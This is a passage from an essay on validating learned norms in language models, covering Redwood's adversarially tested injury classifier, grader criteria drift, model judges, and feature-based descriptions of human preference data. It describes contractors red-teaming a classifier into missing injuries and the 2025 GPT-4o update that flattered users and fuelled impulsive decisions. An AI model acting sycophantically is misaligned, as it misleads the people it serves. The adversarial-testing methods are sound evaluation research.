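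The researchers chose injury because ordinary people can recognise it easily, and they wrote a definition. A sentence counted if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reports that the labellers needed an eight-page document of edge cases to reach agreement. For example, injuring a vampire counted, but injuring a zombie or a skeleton did not. Obscenity would have been much harder, since nobody could have written even a short definition of it.

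Contractors labelled each passage as injurious, not injurious or "unsure". For the final random test of 100,033 passages, two people labelled each one and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 0.391 per cent of the passages. Only 2.4 per cent were injurious, so there was about one disagreement for every six injurious passages.

To improve the classifier, contractors wrote injurious passages that it wrongly accepted, and the researchers added these to its training. GPT-3 paraphrased many of them to provide more examples. Later the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The table compares the original classifier with the final one:

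| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The contractors needed about twice as long to defeat the final classifier as the original, but in the random test each classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages. Ziegler and colleagues used this to illustrate how much effort it takes to measure rare failures by random sampling. Even at 2.2 failures in 100,000, a service with ten million outputs a day would describe an injury 220 times a day. To reach this low rate, the final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, although readers found the surviving stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

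Some of the failures people found were subtle. In one, a man sits in his fireplace and lets the flames "lap at his flesh", and the wording is soothing enough that a hurried reader could miss the injury. Others were blatant, such as one that a researcher found after the paper came out. In about 40 minutes with the tool, he or she produced a gentle romantic scene in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, shouting nonsense about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave this scene a 0.10 per cent probability of containing an injury.

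In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the researchers wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim and regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. They had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few examples of blatant injuries in strange surroundings. The researchers also suspected that it had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style, which would make it look more robust on their examples than it was in general.

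The classifier was tiny by current standards, and a modern model would be much less likely to miss the exploding eyes. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do better but to have much the same problem. If anything, better models make random sampling less informative, because their failures are rarer.

For norms such as tact, the rate at which the project's labellers disagreed may matter more. They disagreed on 10.2 per cent of the passages written to fool the classifier, about 26 times as often as on random ones. People who search for failures tend to find borderline cases, where a second panel may not agree that the model has failed. A developer can reduce this problem by asking searchers for the most obvious violation that the model will accept, and by having new judges confirm it.

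### Judges who change their minds while grading

The new judges may not have a settled standard when they begin. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models grade a model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The participants marked its answers good or bad and listed the criteria a good answer should meet. A program then looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

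The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they discovered many of them by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. As one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For instance, two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

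Another participant twice marked an answer as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. A judge's marks can therefore stay consistent after her opinion has changed, so a consistency check would not reveal the change.

Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to Potter Stewart. They cite the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who defended Stewart by arguing that a subjective judgement need not be irrational, and that a judge may give the best answer he has now and keep thinking. They then ask whether a settled set of correct labels exists.

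Nine developers working for up to 40 minutes can't settle that question, and their criteria might have become stable with more time. The researchers doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to the particular answers participants saw. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found the same drift in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria before and after seeing a model's answers. Afterwards the criteria from all three sources were more alike, because they all now concerned features present in the answers.

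This makes the charge of circularity more serious, since the model's outputs can influence the standard people use to judge it. The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. A developer can try to tell which happened by repeating some early cases at the end, mixing in texts written by people, and giving the final cases to new judges who have seen nothing else. If the new judges reject what the experienced judges accept, the experienced judges have probably adapted to the model.

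### When testers feel uneasy and the measurements look good

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

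The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that feeling alone, and it chose to release it. By the Sunday after the release it was clear that something was wrong, and on the Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

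OpenAI's written specification already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The company suspects that several changes together contributed to the model's sycophancy, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The users in the trial were also judging replies to their own messages, so they were less likely than the testers to recognise a compliment as flattery.

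The testers' success is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable such feelings are. Still, the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had. The company has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good.

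When a new model's conversations feel wrong to testers, the developer can check that impression with a new panel. The testers can save those conversations, and the panel can compare the new model's replies with the old model's without knowing which is which. If the panel shares the testers' unease, the developer can use the conversations to test later versions.

### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model do the judging. They usually compare the model's verdicts with people's to find out whether it can be trusted. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether 90 model responses violated a written rubric, with two people reading each response. The people agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time and with the model judge 86.7 per cent of the time.

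The model judge seems to agree with people almost as often as they agree with each other, but a better judge could agree with them more often than that. If the two people erred independently and equally often, a perfect judge would have matched each of them about 94 per cent of the time. With only 90 responses, the model judge's true agreement rate could also be several points higher or lower than measured.

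Some comparisons favour the model judge. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people labelled 30 responses, and the model judges matched the human majority better than the people matched each other. The researchers concluded that the judges were at least as consistent as human annotators. But a majority vote is less noisy than one person's verdict, so it is easier to match. In the calculation above, a judge no better than the others would agree with another individual 88 per cent of the time and with a majority of three 92.6 per cent. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports a similar result for averaged scores and explains it the same way. A fair comparison would also measure each person against the majority of the others.

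It also helps to check the cases where people agree separately. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models react when users contradict them. A model judge decided whether each reply maintained, modified, replaced or abandoned the original claim. Its kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human coders. But where both humans chose the same answer, the judge chose it 44.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers merged the four options into two, this rose to 85.2 per cent. The judge could tell whether a model had kept its claim, but was less reliable on finer distinctions, even in cases that seemed clear to people.

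Raters may agree more often when a developer asks about one quality at a time. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), human raters agreed on 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of a single attribute, but on only 246 of 396 comparisons of which answer was better overall. Model judges showed the same contrast. The researchers had classed most of the cases as disagreements, which probably lowered the second figure. Even so, people can evidently notice the same qualities and weigh them differently. A judge that scores warmth and brevity accurately may therefore still be wrong about tact.

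Researchers have proposed formal tests of whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn on how well they match the rest of the group, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether the members of a panel that includes the model agree with one another about as well as the members of an all-human panel. This works even when different people have judged different cases, and about 100 cases are often enough. But neither test can catch a mistake that the model and the people share, a limitation that *AltRA-Test* acknowledges. A model can also pass without its verdicts meaning much if the people hardly agree with one another.

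Agreement is even harder to interpret when more than one verdict is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a judge who thinks a remark could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic usually has to pick one. People and models may choose differently in such cases.

Suppose a panel judges 100 remarks, of which 20 could go either way, and the panel calls all 20 "not toxic" when forced to choose. Model A labels every clear remark correctly and rates the other 20 as open, but it answers "toxic" for them when forced to choose. Model B answers "not toxic" for the 20 and gets 10 of the clear remarks wrong. The usual test gives Model A 80 per cent and Model B 90 per cent, so the developer picks Model B despite its errors on clear remarks.

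To avoid this, Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting judges choose every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it. In their simulations, one rating per case with the "maybe" option was as useful for picking a good judge as three ratings per case without it.

They also compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments, and report that the usual method could select a judge 34 per cent worse than the best available. The original raters had to choose one answer, so that figure depends on the researchers' guess about how often someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the probability was 20 per cent or less, the usual method still picked the best judge. At 30 per cent, it picked one that agreed with people on 55 per cent of comments, while another agreed on 84 per cent.

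Model judges could make it practical to look for very rare failures, since a model can read three million outputs and people can't. But the bound on the failure rate then depends on how many failures the judge misses. If it misses half, finding no failures in three million outputs limits the rate to two in a million instead of one. To measure how many it misses, people would have to check the outputs it passed, and they may need to read millions to find one failure. The developer could instead test the judge on failures from a deliberate search, but Redwood's contractors mostly found borderline cases, and a judge's performance on those may be a poor guide to what it misses in ordinary use.

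## Finding out in words what the model has learned

A panel can judge a model only on the cases the panel sees, so it may approve a model that rejects slang instead of obscenity. A second check is to describe in words what the model has learned and ask people whether they accept the description. If the panel were told that the model rejects passages for containing slang, it would object without having to read any passages.

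This works only if the statement is true of the model. A developer can look for such statements in the judgements used for training, in the model's answers to questions about itself, and in the numbers inside the model. The judgements are the easiest to study, but the model can learn something else from them, so a description of the judgements may not be true of the model.

### Describing the judgements

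Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find patterns in preference comparisons without deciding beforehand what to look for. They applied it to seven datasets:

- LMArena, votes from a website where users compare chatbots' replies;
- Community Alignment and PRISM, conversations about people's values;
- HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic's early assistant;
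- Reddit comments, ranked by upvotes;
- PKU-SafeRLHF, comparisons about safety;
- the mixture of comparisons behind Tulu 3, an open model.

They removed questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding. The method then has four steps:

1. A program turns each reply into 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning, and subtracts the second reply's numbers from the first's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, using about four of them for each pair. A feature is positive when the first reply has more of some quality and negative when the second has more.
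3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the replies differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies this description to 300 new pairs. If its answers don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature.
4. A regression estimates how each remaining feature changes the chance that a judge prefers a reply.

The formula in the last step resembles Bradley and Terry's:

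P(first reply preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Judges often favour longer replies, so without the term for length, a feature's β might include the effect of length. If β is 0.5, raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 62 per cent.

The first three steps don't use the verdicts, so a developer can run them before paying a panel and see which differences a model could learn from the comparisons. For example, contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, but PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment's replies came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

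To see how much of the judges' behaviour the features capture, Movva and colleagues predicted held-out verdicts from them and compared the result with an ordinary reward model. They measured accuracy by AUC. Take one comparison that the first reply won and one that it lost. AUC is the probability that the model favours the first reply more strongly in the comparison it won, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They report these figures for five of the datasets:

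| Dataset | 32 features | All 1,536 numbers | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance that the features recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

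An average of 67 per cent is impressive for four active features per pair, but the range is wide. The features did best on LMArena partly because the reward model itself could predict so little there.

Some judges in Community Alignment had explained in writing why they chose a reply. The method never used these explanations, so the researchers could check the features against them. In 60.4 per cent of 5,000 comparisons, a language model found that the explanation matched at least one active feature. The rate was 33.3 per cent when the explanation was compared with four inactive features picked at random. For example, one judge preferred a plan for a cycling tour because the list made it easier to follow, and the strongest feature for that pair concerned lists.

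The chance rate of one in three suggests that some descriptions are vague or that the matching was generous. The judges' explanations also may not give the real reasons for their choices, as was the case with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. A match may mean only that a judge and a language model find the same reason plausible.

### Preferences that the judges might disown

On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered a reply's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature there. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, one reply typically rightly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Avoiding sexual roleplay or sexual descriptions lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. This effect remained when Movva and colleagues excluded every comparison that contained a refusal, so voters'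 dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain it.

The researchers then reversed the verdicts on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes had picked the safe answer to only 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25 per cent. A new reward model trained on the altered votes scored 46.2 per cent. That is still poor, but the researchers had used only one feature to choose which verdicts to reverse, and accuracy on other subjects hardly changed.

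In effect, the researchers read a description of what the votes rewarded, rejected it and overruled the voters without consulting them. Many people who enjoy getting an answer to a toxic request might still say no if asked whether chatbots in general should comply with such requests. They might also say yes, and then the developer would have to decide whether LMArena's users are the community whose norm the model should follow.

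Some judges may not share a preference that holds on average. The judges in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs. A developer who asks people "Do you accept that good replies use lists?" can therefore expect some to say no, even if the description of the data is accurate.

### Testing the words alone

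The figures in the table come from the features' numerical values, not from their descriptions, which may capture the features badly. When a model was given only a feature's description, its answers had an average correlation of 0.33 with the feature's values across the seven datasets, though this average includes features that the researchers later dropped.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether written principles can capture the verdicts. Its method starts with the verdicts and looks for principles that would reproduce them, whereas Constitutional AI starts with written principles. A language model reads each comparison and its verdict, then suggests principles that might explain the verdict, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then judges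 the comparisons using each principle, and the researchers keep the principles that apply often enough and reproduce the most verdicts. Finally, a model given only this short list of principles judges the comparisons again.

The model that applies the principles in the final test can already predict much of what people like, so it might agree with the judges even without the list. Findeis and colleagues therefore also tested preferences that a model would not predict, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry, and the lists helped a great deal.

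They also took ordinary human verdicts and reversed every one. GPT-4o agreed with only 27 per cent of the reversed verdicts without guidance, and with 66 per cent when given a list of principles drawn from 65 other comparisons. But telling it to choose the opposite of its usual choice would have produced about 73 per cent agreement. On the original verdicts, GPT-4o agreed slightly less often with a list than without one. The researchers suggest that the list distracted it from a subtler understanding it already had.

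The two methods tend to find different things. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest features or principles from each method and counted how many significantly predicted the verdicts when considered together with the other nine. The total was 43 out of 50 for their own method and 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals and found broader principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity. Both sets still contributed when the researchers combined them, so a developer could use both. A panel would probably find it easier to say whether it accepts a specific statement about refusals than a broad one about clarity, which hardly anyone would reject.

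A developer can also apply either method to the trained model's choices instead of the panel's. The model makes a choice in each comparison, and the program looks for patterns in those choices. This could reveal that the model relies on a proxy feature such as slang, if the comparisons include both harmless slang and obscenity in polite language.

### Asking the model

An easier way to get a description is to ask the model for one. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. This work was separate from their study of emergent misalignment. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with open models and three behaviours in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*.

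One model learned to prefer gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward, to smaller, certain rewards. Another learned to write insecure code. The third learned a game in which it had to get the other player to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first or revealing the aim. The researchers asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that fitted the training. With the most extensive fine-tuning, all the answers about gambling fitted, as did 82 per cent of those about code and 68 to 72 per cent of those about the word game.

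In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices, for example between flats, using random weights for qualities such as natural light and quiet. The models could then report fairly accurately how much each quality counted in their choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have given the right answers by repeating what people usually want in a flat. Further training in explaining choices made the reports more accurate, even for other kinds of decision.

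These results are promising for a developer, but a correct report need not come from anything like self-examination. Bozoukov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and instead added one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model then described itself about as accurately as the fine-tuned one did. The added numbers may simply make everything to do with risk more likely, both risky choices and the word "risk" when someone asks for a one-word answer. The numbers that worked for gambling had almost no effect on reports about code, so there was no sign of a general ability to describe whatever the model had learned.

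*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses a similar case to explain what genuine introspection would require. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without recognising anything about its own state. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words, and must not have inferred it by reading its own earlier output.

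To test this, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the activation pattern for a concept such as "all capitals" to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable conditions. Even when they succeeded, the models added details that nobody could verify and that they may have invented. Lindsey concludes that the ability is real but highly unreliable, and may improve as models become more capable.

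A developer checking a norm only needs the model's report to be accurate and to change when the norm does, however the model arrives at it. To test this, the developer could fine-tune a second copy on verdicts that deliberately penalise slang and a third on verdicts that ignore it, then ask all three copies the same questions. If all three reports describe a norm against obscenity but not slang, they are useless for checking the norm.

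The behaviours in these experiments were also easy to name. "Risk" and "insecure" are ordinary words, and some of the questions included them. If a model has learned a slightly wrong version of tact, there is no such word for its error. When a developer asks what it learned, it may reply that it tries to be considerate, but a model that had learned tact correctly would give the same answer.

### Reading a reward model's features

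An ordinary reward model gives no indication of what raised or lowered a score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a sum that someone can take apart:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Each *z* is the strength of one feature in the reply, and each *w* is the weight that training gave to that feature. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 model. They then removed the model's later layers, attached the autoencoder, and trained the weights and the earlier layers on about 80,000 preference comparisons. The largest version has 65,536 features, but at most 192 can be active for any one reply, and the rest add nothing to the score.

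GPT-4o read the passages that activated each feature and described what they had in common. One feature with a positive weight was labelled "ethical considerations", and one with a negative weight was labelled "derogatory and offensive".

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely associated with safe replies, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored a new set of replies. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and stayed about the same for everything else, including the worse answers to the same questions. The feature therefore affects the score, and mostly where it should. Making the scores readable did not reduce accuracy either. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, the best commercial model in the comparison.

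This is good evidence of how the feature affects the score, but weaker evidence that its description is right. A feature that responded only to stock phrases of refusal would probably have passed the same test. Some of the published examples fit their labels loosely. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a polite invitation to ask further questions, which has little to do with ethics. Those for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases.

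A better way to test a description is to write new passages and see which ones activate the feature. If the label is "coarse language", someone can write coarse passages on new subjects and clean passages on the subjects where the feature was strongest. The developer should do this before showing the label to a panel, since the panel cannot tell whether it is accurate.

### Why people may accept a false description

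People can prefer one description of their own judgements to another that predicts those judgements at least as well. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes two experiments in which each participant made 20 choices, either between two actions in a moral dilemma or between two films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements that a program had inferred from it, such as that they love emotional depth in films. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could adjust it on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

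The program then built two models of each participant's preferences, one from the choices alone and one that also used the edits. Participants compared summaries of the two without knowing which was which. In the table, positive numbers favour the model that used the edits.

| | Keep or remove | Change the level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other choices, dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Accuracy on other choices, films | −0.7 points (no clear effect) | +2.6 points |
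| Preference for its summary, dilemmas | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| Preference for its summary, films | +1.07 | +1.37 |

Predictions usually improved when people corrected the statements. But in the group that kept or removed statements about films, participants clearly preferred the summary based on their edits, even though the edits hadn't improved accuracy. One likely reason is that the summary repeated what they had just told the program about themselves. The two measures also don't cover exactly the same models, because Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings they tuned afterwards, while participants judged summaries from the original settings.

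A description can also predict verdicts well and still give the wrong reason for them. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. The judges were probably objecting to irrelevance, because when Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the judges placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these verdicts might give lower scores to replies about sustainability even when a user wants to hear about it.

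Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several descriptions may fit the same verdicts equally well, and nothing in their method shows that the judges used any of them. This is harder to notice because a language model writes the descriptions. It was trained on many explanations of why people like things, so it tends to produce reasons that sound sensible. The panel has heard the same explanations and is likely to find the reasons sensible too.

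The developer should therefore attach cases to any statement put to the panel, especially cases where the statement and its rivals imply different verdicts. For example, "The model marks down replies about sustainability" could be shown with a reply to a user who asked for a cheap hotel and a reply to one who asked how to travel with less pollution. If the panel rejects a statement that its verdicts support, its members can judge the relevant cases again. If they change their verdicts, the developer can correct the training examples. If they don't, either the statement misdescribes what they are responding to, or they hold a standard that they would rather not admit to.

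### Would a complete description turn the norm into a rule?

Checking a norm this way seems paradoxical. If a model had learned the norm and a developer could describe completely what it had learned, that description would be the missing rule, and nobody would have needed to fine-tune a model on examples. But if no complete description is possible, it is unclear what the panel could accept or reject.

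A description of what the model has learned can be useful without being complete. If the panel reads that the model marks down slang, it can reject that rule without knowing anything else about the model. Descriptions are better for finding faults like this than for proving that the model has none.

People may also be unable to follow a complete description. The weights of a reward model describe its verdicts exactly, and a computer can apply them to any reply. But a person would have to measure up to 192 features in each reply, many of them without a clear name, and add up their weighted values to several decimal places. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle was correct and far shorter, but cyclists could not ride by following it either. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that every learnable norm has a pattern in the plain facts, it might only be possible to state that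 pattern in a form that people cannot follow.

Other descriptions are easy to follow only if you already recognise the norm. "Select the more polite output" helps GPT-4o to predict verdicts because GPT-4o can already judge politeness, but, like "serious value" in *Miller*, it is not an explicit rule.

Sometimes a description will pass both tests. Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet on chick sexing described what the experts had learned, and novices could follow it. A developer who finds a similar description for a norm of taste can replace much of the fine-tuning with a written rule. The developer can check whether the description works by testing it on outsiders, as with any other written rule.

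### What the features leave unexplained

On average, Movva and colleagues' features missed about a third of the reward model's improvement over chance. Much of that third could have more mundane causes than a part of the norm that no one can put into words.

Random disagreement among the judges can't explain why the features did worse than the reward model, because the reward model can't predict careless verdicts on held-out comparisons either. Such verdicts do help to explain why the reward model reached only 0.766 and not 1.

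Most of the missing third of the reward model's gain is lost before the method learns features or describes them in words. A regression on all 1,536 numbers recovered only 77 per cent of the gain, which accounts for 23 of the 33 missing percentage points. Those numbers describe only the replies, not the user's request, and they may not capture whether a reply is factually correct. When the researchers let the request and the reply interact, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, but the average gain across datasets was under 0.01. Learning 128 features instead of 32 did not improve the predictions, and more of the features duplicated one another.

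The regression also gives every feature a fixed weight. It can capture that jokes usually help or usually hurt, but not that a joke helps when the widow tells it and hurts when a guest does. Moral particularists would expect such a formula to miss something, and a reward model can combine features in more complicated ways. Some of the missing third may therefore be combinations that a patient person could still describe.

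Whatever better features and richer formulas still fail to recover would be the best candidate for a tacit part of what the model has learned, but nobody has measured it. The HH-RLHF results hint at such a part, because the features recovered only 30 per cent there and Bai and colleagues had mostly let their workers judge by their own sense of "helpful" and "harmless". But the workers were also judging replies in the middle of conversations, where much depends on what came before, so missing context may explain the loss instead. If it does, features that include the conversation should recover most of the loss. If the workers were responding to something that resists description, the reward model should still do better than the features, however much context they include.
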